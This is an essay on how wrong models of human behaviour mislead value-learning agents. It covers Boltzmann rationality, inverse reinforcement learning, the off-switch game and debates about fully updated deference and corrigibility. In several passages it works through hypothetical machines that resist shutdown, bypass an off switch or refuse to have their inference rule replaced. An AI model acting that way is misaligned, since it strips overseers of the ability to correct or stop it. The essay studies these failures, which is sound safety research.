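An error in the size of a preference is harmless when the agent only has to choose between A and B, but it can lead to an error of sign when the agent weighs one preference against another. Suppose Ann and Ben share a pot. Ann prefers tea by 2 but chooses carelessly (β = 0.5), so she picks tea 73% of the time. Ben prefers coffee by 1 and chooses carefully (β = 2), so he picks coffee 88% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 1 for both infers a gap of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, so it makes coffee, although tea has the higher total utility. The same error can occur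 when the agent weighs one person's preferences against each other, if that person chooses holidays carefully and lunch carelessly.

A wrong β also changes how sure the agent is. Suppose it considers two utility functions equally probable, one that values tea 1 more than coffee and one that values coffee 1 more than tea, and then sees a visitor choose coffee once. With β = 1 it still gives the tea function a probability of 27%, but with β = 5 it gives it less than 1%. An agent that overestimates people's reliability therefore treats a single mistaken choice as near proof. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of β on simulated demonstrators ranging from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating their rationality worked better than overestimating it, and when there was little data, the best results came from deliberately assuming less rationality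 than they had. Choosing a lower β is therefore a useful rule for a designer who is unsure of it, though the evidence comes from one method and small grid worlds.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the parameter β from one comparison to the next, so that choices probably affected by a bias have less influence on the learned scores. This limits the damage but can't undo an error of sign, because even at β = 0 the agent only ignores the comparison and doesn't treat it as evidence for the rejected answer.

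### Actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans list ways a model of humans can be wrong even if it accounts well for people's biases. A designer may misjudge what people can do, what they know, or what they are working towards.

If the designer wrongly assumes that a person could have taken an action, the machine may conclude that the person didn't take it because they strongly dislike it. The designer also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex. If the software labels the blow as a choice, it already treats the blow as evidence of what he values.

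A value learner that is wrong about what a person knows can easily infer the opposite of what she wants. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk and not a drink. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

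Steinhardt and Evans simulated what happens when the likelihood is wrong about how a person plans. In the simulation, a person has nine days to do a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 whichever day she does it, and the machine has to infer how much she values having it done. The first machine assumed that she was rational apart from random noise, and a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. After she had waited for six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second machine allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to immediate effort, and it never assigned a high probability to her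 not caring about the paper. The second machine's designer had to think of procrastination as a possibility, but didn't have to know that this particular person procrastinates.

Long plans also make it harder to notice a bad model. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull exercises to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys dull exercises predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days. A model that has her goal right but her timetable slightly wrong on two days scores 98, so a designer who chose by accuracy would keep the first one. A machine using that model would keep giving her exercises even after a shortcut to the goal had appeared.

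One could object that a model that represented her goal would better predict the details of how she studies, because those details would show that she is preparing for something. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. They point out that linguists had good evidence that sentences have a tree structure, but the language models that predicted text best did not use it.

### Teachers and people who just get on with it

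Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what a designer should assume if she doesn't know whether people will try to teach the robot their goals, as they do in an assistance game. A literal human simply pursues her goal, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot is built to expect a literal human, and a pedagogic robot is built to expect a pedagogic one.

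In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, whereas a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed and sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot lowers this probability to 1/3, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to 0. If the person was pedagogic, the literal robot is right to lower its probability but doesn't lower it enough. If the grass is allowed and the person was literal, she takes the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot then wrongly becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

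Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic humans, R₀ and R₁ the matching robots, and V(H, R) the payoff that a human and a robot share. Then

V(H₁, R₁) ≥ V(H₁, R₀) ≥ V(H₀, R₀) ≥ V(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects. The middle step holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. So a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human.

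They then tested the robots on data from an experiment by Ho and others, in which sixty people moved through small coloured grids. Participants earned 10 points for reaching the goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per tile, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. The pedagogic robot did worst with the people who weren't teaching, as expected from the proof. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with the people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

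Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model fit only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate there, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

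The pedagogic model nevertheless predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did. A mixture of the two predicted them better still, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that a human model can be better at prediction and worse at inference, and their proof can be restated with an example about drinks. Of nine visitors, three want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers say "tea" and one says "either". Four of the coffee drinkers say "coffee" and two say "either". The robot starts by treating each drink as equally likely. If its human model matches these frequencies exactly, hearing "either" leaves the probability of coffee at 1/2. A worse model, on which two thirds of coffee drinkers say "either", makes the robot favour coffee by two to one. Those are the correct odds, because two of the three visitors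 who say "either" want coffee.

The less accurate model does better here only because its error offsets a wrong prior. If the robot knew that two thirds of visitors want coffee, the accurate model would also give two-to-one odds for coffee, and the other model would put the odds too high. A designer therefore can't judge a likelihood separately from the prior she uses with it. If she has assigned people their goals, she can directly test how often the whole system recovers them. Milli and Dragan's data allowed that test, and the model that predicted less well recovered the goal more often.

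### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a better human model always leads to a better reward function. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ. They compare the person's behaviour with the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

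Hong and colleagues first show that if actions vary continuously, then for any human model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very far from the learned one. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1, and the machine sees one person set it to 1 and infers that she likes high settings. In fact she likes low settings, and she behaves as the model predicts for such a person, except that she is strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole barely differs from the model's predictions, but the machine's only observation fell inside it. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to depart from the model in exactly the situations the machine observed.

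Their second result gives a condition that excludes such quirks. The condition is strong log-concavity, which says that the logarithm of an action's probability, drawn as a graph against θ, always curves downwards by at least some amount c. The graph then has a single peak, so each action points towards one region of values for θ. Under this condition,

average of (learned θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) · D,

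where D is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with her true reward function. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error.

The two snack examples illustrate the bound. Let θ be the utility gap between A and B, and let the model assume β = 1. The careless chooser has a true gap of 2, so the model predicts that she picks A 88% of the time, but she picks it 73% of the time. This gives D ≈ 0.083. The smallest curvature for gaps between 1 and 2 is c ≈ 0.105, so the error in the learned gap can be at most about 1.25. The actual error is 1. Because her true gap is larger than 1.25, the machine can't get the sign wrong. The woman who expects chocolate has a true gap of −1, so the model predicts that she picks A 27% of the time, but she also picks it 73% of the time. D is now about 0.46, and the bound is about 2.2. The actual error is 2,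 which is enough to reverse a gap of 1. Under the theorem, small modelling errors therefore can't reverse the sign of a strong preference, and a false belief counts as a large error, as it should.

Hong and colleagues require both the person and the model to be log-concave. With plenty of data, only the model needs to be, because the learned θ is then the point where the model fits best, and the model's curvature limits how far the true θ can be from that point. This helps the designer, who can calculate c from a formula she wrote. But she can calculate D, which depends on the true reward function, only in tasks where she already knows the goal.

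Natural behaviour can also violate the condition. A student who doesn't care about tomorrow's exam goes to the cinema, one who cares somewhat stays in to study, and one who cares a great deal finished studying last week and also goes to the cinema. Seeing a student at the cinema is therefore evidence for two separate regions of θ. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

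Their experiments support the optimistic result. In grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, and in Lunar Lander they misjudged the spacecraft's power or were still learning to fly. In every case, when the model was close to the person's behaviour, the inferred reward was close to the true one. The researchers also had ten real people play Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The program tended to crash before it had travelled far enough sideways, because people didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers then built human models by mixing this program with a nearly perfect pilot. The larger the imitating program's share of the mix, the more accurately the machine inferred where the players were trying to land.

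This is encouraging, but the tests were easy. Each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved their model of real players by adding more of the players' recorded behaviour, so each step made the model more accurate. A designer who replaces one theory of human error with another may fix one mistake but introduce a new one.

Two papers examine assumptions behind such results. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. It assumes that a person's total error about her own rewards grows more slowly than time, so her average error shrinks towards zero. The office worker who never tries the curry fails this condition. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a method that trains language models on people's comparisons without a separate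 reward model. It considers comparisons that no set of scores can reproduce, such as those of the reader who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, there is no true θ to measure an error from. A designer can look for such cycles in her data, so the assumption that some set of scores fits the comparisons is one of the easier ones to test.

### Opposite goals and similar behaviour

Hong and colleagues measure error by distance, which can hide an error of sign. Utility gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but they lead an agent that maximizes utility to make opposite choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask which mistakes leave the learned reward function ranking all possible policies in the same order as the true one. For the Boltzmann model, the only mistake that does this is a β that is wrong by the same factor in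 every situation. For a model that assumes people always choose optimally, no mistake preserves the ranking.

Skalse and Abate also consider a weaker aim, that the learned and true reward functions should agree about the best policies. The Boltzmann model achieves this as long as the person's most frequent choice in every situation is the best one. This condition holds for careless tea drinkers but not for the woman who expects chocolate. Where it holds, though, the machine could copy the person's most frequent choice without a utility function. It needs a utility function for situations in which nobody has seen the person act. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee agreement about the best policies once the environment works differently, even if the model of the person is perfect.

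*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a measure of how bad a mistake is. It ignores any difference between two reward functions that doesn't affect how they rank policies, including a difference in overall scale. Two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies the same way and 1 apart if they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

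Under the Boltzmann model, nearly opposite reward functions can produce nearly identical behaviour. If one visitor picks tea 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, the model gives them opposite preferences, and a tiny error in the likelihood or the count would reverse either one. If β = 1, each preference is a utility difference of only 0.004, so the mistake hardly matters. But if people are so careless that β = 0.001, the same percentages imply a difference of 4.

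Discounting means valuing a reward less because it comes later. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate differs even slightly from the person's own, the learned reward function can be 0.5 away from the true one. The same is true if the model is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Economists' estimates of how people discount vary considerably, so nobody can expect to get the rate exactly right.

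Suppose, for example, that a loan is worth 1,000 to a woman now, and repaying it next year will cost her 1,010. She values next year at 99% of this year, so she is indifferent to taking the loan. A machine that assumes 99.5% observes her indifference and infers that repaying costs her 1,005. If it keeps using its own rate for loans of this kind, its errors about the rate and the repayment cost cancel, and it chooses as she would. Now suppose the lender offers her an extra year to repay at no charge. The loan is then worth 10 to her but only 5 by the machine's calculation, so the machine turns it down for an alternative worth 7. If the loan were a thousand times larger, the error would be too, even with the same two discount rates.

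Hong and colleagues show that an error in the discount rate changes behaviour by at most a fixed multiple of that error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, although the two seem opposed, because Hong and colleagues limit how large rewards can be and assume that behaviour determines θ, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with huge rewards that cancel out. The multiple can be enormous, however. In a grid world like the one Hong and colleagues use, with five actions, rewards of at most 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula guarantees only that D is at most 500, while mistaking raisins for chocolate produced a D of 0.46. A bound that large is useless, so the case for optimism rests on the experiments.

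A designer could exclude the troublesome reward functions from the pool, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but she would have to be sure that the true one wasn't among them. This is easier to judge for a delivery robot than for a person's whole life, in which large losses now and large gains later are common.

### What evaluators overlook

An evaluator's false beliefs cause sign errors in the learned utility, so it helps to include those beliefs in the likelihood, as Lang and Forré propose. In another of their examples, an evaluator reads several pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them.

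Suppose a reviewer gives 10 points to a program that works and takes off 8 for a vulnerability that she notices. The first program is sound and gets 10. The second has a vulnerability that she misses, so it also gets 10. A machine that assumes she saw the vulnerability infers that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities, while a machine that accounts for her mistake infers nothing about them from that score. She then notices a vulnerability in a third program and gives it 2. The machine that accounts for her mistake can now infer the penalty of 8, and also that the second program deserved only 2. The other machine assumes she saw both vulnerabilities, so it has to fit one penalty to scores of 10 and 2. If it minimizes squared error, it infers a penalty of 4.

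Lang and Forré prove that the machine can recover the evaluator's return function, which assigns a value to each complete course of events, if her beliefs are known and the model is "complete". A model is complete if no two candidate return functions would lead her to give the same scores to everything she has evaluated. The model is incomplete with only the first two programs, because every possible penalty fits her scores.

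Once a designer has written down what the evaluator believes about each program, the designer can check completeness with linear algebra and, if the check fails, look for more programs to show the evaluator. The beliefs are harder to check because an evaluator can't report a vulnerability she didn't notice, so the designer has to plant some and count how many the evaluator finds.

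## Whether uncertainty lets a wrong likelihood be corrected

Planted vulnerabilities can reveal only the kinds of mistake a designer has thought of, so some errors in the likelihood will probably survive until the agent is in use. These errors would matter much less if people could still stop the agent and correct it. Stuart Russell and his colleagues argue that an agent unsure of its goal has a reason to let people do this.

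### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give a machine three options. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The machine is designed to maximize the value to the human, but it isn't given U.

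Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob doesn't book, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, so Rob asks. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, but asking is still worth slightly more than booking at once, 40.5 compared with 40.

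Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives if she is rational, meaning that she allows an action exactly when it is good for her. In that case, waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

But the machine learns from the human's answer only through a likelihood. Suppose Rob gets Alice's answer wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad. If the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. If the range is −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should ask as long as ε is below about 31%. If Rob instead believes that people say the opposite of what they want four times out of five, like the polite drinks agent, then obeying her answer is worth −2.8 and Rob books the hotel.

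Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Δ is the machine's gain from waiting instead of choosing the better of its other two options. π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty makes the first term larger, as long as the slope is positive on average. If people in the human model tend to block the actions that are better for them, the slope is negative and the machine never waits. So the likelihood that may need correcting also determines whether the machine will accept a correction.

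Designers can't avoid this problem by making the machine extremely unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use. Neth adds that some agents may reasonably refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse it because the evidence could be misleading, and one that doubts it will apply Bayes' rule correctly may prefer not to learn.

The result also assumes that the machine is trying to maximize the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a machine to do this a difficult open problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a machine that estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates, but its example assumes that the human and the machine know the same prior, which is unlikely in practice.

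Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. If there were other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that whether the machine defers therefore depends on where it can get information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

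### Learning first and deferring never

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a general objection that Yudkowsky builds on this possibility. In its example, a machine considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the true one. People act on their own function V, and the machine believes that people pursuing V will score fairly well on whichever of the three is true. The machine starts to maximize U₁ and then sees its programmers moving towards the off switch. It concludes that U₁ was wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 1/2 each.

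Suppose two functions remain, and a machine that knows which is true can score 100 on it. The best outcome for either function scores 0 on the other, and the best compromise scores 55 on both. Left to themselves, people would score 60 on whichever is true.

| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keeps maximizing U₁ | about 0 |
| Switches to U₂, or to U₃ | 50 |
| Pursues the best compromise | 55 |
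| Lets people switch it off | 60 |
| Stays on, learns which function is true, then maximizes it | up to 100 |

Adding the last row makes the machine resist being switched off. Without that row, it lets people switch it off, even though it could do much better than they can if it knew what to aim at. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a version in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI can ask people what the colour is, so it doesn't need to leave them in charge to get it right.

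The machine defers to people only because it expects them to act differently depending on which utility function is true, and if they do, it can learn the answer by watching them. If a designer made it believe that it couldn't learn any more, it would have no reason to defer. It would then maximize the average of the remaining functions, which is itself a single utility function.

In Arbital's notation, T is the function the machine would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably get. If T is far from what people want, and the machine can foresee this, it has a reason to resist correction now, before it has learned anything.

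The machine judges any repair by the likelihood it already has, so shutdown may not be worth much more than 60 to it, even if people who switch off a machine usually mean to repair it and switch it on again. Suppose a designer offers to replace the drinks agent's polite rule with the plain-speaking one. Using its present rule, the agent calculates that it will bring the right drink 80% of the time and that an agent that took visitors at their word would be right only 20% of the time, so it has a reason to refuse.

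### Russell's replies

Russell answered these arguments in the exchange that Alexander printed. He pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so in the off-switch game the machine would propose it and wait, unless it was already certain that people would agree. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody should mind, and if it isn't, the machine can't be sure that people would agree. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that the machine will protect itself now because it can foresee that point.

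Russell is right if the machine trusts people's judgment about whether it should stay on, because their refusal to leave it on would then show that staying on was bad for them. But a machine that expects to know better than they do after a little more observation doesn't have this reason to accept a refusal. Whether it expects this depends on its model of people.

Russell also thinks the example depends on a peculiar prior. He says an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one that is "0.1% different", people would still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own.

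This depends on what the 0.1% measures. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100 and the learned function is never wrong by more than 0.1 about any outcome. It can overrate its top-ranked outcome by at most 0.1 and underrate the best outcome by at most 0.1, so maximizing it loses at most 0.2. Russell's conclusion is then essentially correct, because few people would insist on an off switch to avoid so small a loss. But a function that is exactly right about 999 outcomes out of a thousand, and gives a catastrophe a score of 200, is also 0.1% different in a sense, and an agent that maximizes it will choose the catastrophe. Evidence about everyday life mostly tests the function on everyday outcomes, so it supports the claim that the function is right about most outcomes much better than the claim that it is never far wrong about any.

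A more direct defence of assistance games is that Yudkowsky's example is unfair, because V isn't among U₁, U₂ and U₃. If it were, and the machine correctly believed that staying on would score 100 instead of 60, people would be making a mistake by reaching for the switch, because staying on would be better by their own standards. On this view, the example shows that a prior should include the truth, which nobody disputes, and nothing further about deference.

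This is a good criticism of the example, but it makes the machine's resistance harmless only if the machine's learning would end at V. The designer therefore still needs a procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Christiano's lookup table already posed that problem, and people want an off switch largely because they doubt they can solve it. A more capable machine should make fewer errors about the world, but greater capability won't by itself correct an error in the rule that turns evidence into utilities.

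A more modest hope is that research on human error will advance quickly enough that the best available likelihood is always good enough for the machines in use at the time. That could work for a while, especially if machines help with the research, but it relies on a good likelihood, not on the machine letting people stop it.

### A pool without the truth

Participants in the debate tend to conflate two errors. The prior may assign zero probability to the true utility function, or it may include that function while the likelihood relates the evidence to utility functions incorrectly. Russell's reply about priors addresses only the first error.

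An agent can become confident in a wrong candidate when the right one is missing. Suppose a visitor wants cocoa, which isn't in the drinks agent's pool, and says "tea" or "coffee" at random. The agent expects tea drinkers to say "tea" 80% of the time and coffee drinkers to say it 20% of the time, so each remark multiplies or divides the odds of tea over coffee by four. After a hundred remarks, an ordinary split of 55 to 45 leaves odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, in favor of a drink she doesn't especially want. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect for two candidates that predict 0.2 and 0.8 when the true figure is one half. The candidates are equally bad, but an agent can easily become convinced that one is much better.

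*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a missing candidate can affect the off switch. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, and the machine assigns each value of θ a probability of 1/2. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine values the risky action at 54 when θ is 1.

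With the sign error, the machine prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so the human's orders make no difference. In 5% of cases the machine has the error and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average. Adding an off switch that the machine may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects either 2 or 54 from carrying on and being off is worth 0. The machine is still uncertain about θ, but it isn't uncertain about the sign, which is where the error is.

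If the programmers instead wire the switch so that the machine must obey it, the human can order the safe action and press the switch only if the machine heads for the risky one. This gives her a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. But if the faulty machine can bypass the part of the game where the switch works, it does, because it allows for people occasionally pressing switches by mistake.

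Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correct machine switch itself off, which makes it useless. A reward that exactly offsets what the machine loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong.

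*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a milder version of the problem. A human gives a robot orders, and the robot infers from them what she wants and may disobey. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys her, and a robot whose model is right serves her better than a blindly obedient one would.

If the robot doesn't know about some of the features a person cares about, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that simply follows orders. For example, a robot might assume that people like tea better either with more sugar or with less. If a visitor asks for one spoonful when she could have none or two, none of the preferences the robot considers makes one spoonful the best choice. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake and brings her none or two. Superfluous features do much less harm,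 because they make the robot more obedient and it still learns what the person wants in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

They also propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing something. A robot that chooses the reward function under which a person's orders are most probable should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. So the robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

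Carey replies that other errors can defeat the test. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as one and always carries out the worse one. The robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes its own test, but if the better action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

### When the true candidate loses

Now suppose that the visitor wants tea, that tea is in the pool, and that she says "tea" 90% of the time. The agent uses the polite rule, so it expects "tea" from 20% of tea drinkers and 80% of coffee drinkers. Each time she says "tea" the odds for coffee rise fourfold, and each time she says "coffee" they fall to a quarter. In ten remarks she says "tea" nine times and "coffee" once on average, which multiplies the odds for coffee by 4^8, or about 65,000. The average factor per remark is 4^0.8, or about 3.

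The prior can only delay this. If the agent started with odds of a million to one in favour of tea, it would typically favour coffee after about thirteen remarks. The agent approaches certainty about the wrong drink even though nobody gave tea a probability of zero. Russell's claim that this could happen only with an absurd prior is therefore false if the likelihood can be wrong too.

With enough independent data, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from what actually happens. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first analysis of this result, in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to far larger pools of candidates. For the visitor, the divergence is about 0.04 for the coffee candidate and 1.15 for the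 tea candidate. The posterior therefore concentrates on the coffee candidate, because it predicts her remarks better, even though it is false about her.

A value learner also influences the evidence it gets. If it never offers anyone the curry, it never finds out who likes it. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend Berk's result to agents like this. Such an agent's beliefs come to concentrate on the hypotheses that fit best given how often it has taken each action, and its actions may never settle down. In one example, a teacher judges the effects of praise and criticism without allowing for regression to the mean. Students tend to do worse after an unusually good performance, whatever the teacher says, so praise appears to harm them.

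Some errors in the likelihood are harmless. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot uses the reward function that makes the orders most probable, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards and so doesn't change the robot's actions. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that also uses a prior, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. Simpler estimates may therefore be safer than the theoretically optimal one, but the result covers only errors of scale, not errors like the polite rule, which reverses the ranking.

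Milli and colleagues' test might still catch the polite rule. The agent would want to disobey every first order, and a designer who treats that as a warning sign would make it obedient, so the visitor would get her tea. But the correction would come from the designer's added assumption that people mostly ask for what they want, not from the agent's uncertainty.

### Several likelihoods at once

A designer could go further and give the agent several likelihoods, with a probability for each. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with β. Their robot arm learns β together with a person's objective as she shows it how to move a cup. If her movements fit one of its candidate objectives, it infers that objective and a high β. In one simulation, the demonstration kept the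 cup away from the person's body, which none of the candidates took into account. The robot then spread its probability almost evenly over all the candidates, at the lowest values of β, which in effect indicated that none of them explained the demonstration well.

A robot that can't explain a correction must still decide what to do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, in some settings, ignore the correction and carry on with its task. Milli and colleagues' robot would obey instead. The difference is important if the correction is an attempt to stop the robot.

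A low β reveals a poor fit, but a wrong interpretation can fit very well. The polite agent expects coffee drinkers to say "tea" 80% of the time and hears it 90% of the time. If it can adjust how strongly people reverse their requests, it will settle on 90% and be as confident as it can be that they want coffee. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the pool grows, and it would then take a lot more human input to expose the mistake.

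Suppose instead that the agent considers both the plain-speaking rule (0.9 and 0.1) and the polite rule (0.2 and 0.8) possible. A plain-spoken tea drinker now fits the visitor's remarks best, just ahead of a polite coffee drinker. The odds between them shift by only about 4% per remark, so an agent that starts from even odds needs about eighty remarks to reach twenty to one. It can tell the two apart only because the polite rule isn't an exact mirror image of the plain-speaking one.

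If the polite rule is 0.1 and 0.9, her remarks can't separate the two explanations. An agent that starts out 95% sure that she is plain-spoken will end up 95% sure that she wants tea, and stay there. This is better than being certain that she wants coffee, but the 95% came from the designer, and her remarks can't test it. To learn more, the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as the old cards that recorded what an earlier visitor really wanted.

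Uncertainty over likelihoods can also make an agent willing to accept a correction. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to the plain-speaking rule and its mirror image, the polite rule, so it expects to bring the right drink half the time. A designer who knows the visitor then tells the agent that the visitor is plain-spoken. If the agent believes the designer, it now expects to be right 90% of the time, so it has a reason to accept the correction, whereas the agent that was certain of the polite rule had a reason to refuse one. This works only if someone has included the right likelihood among the possibilities and the agent also has a likelihood for what designers say. An agent that thought designers politely say the opposite of what they mean would become surer of the polite rule after hearing the same statement.
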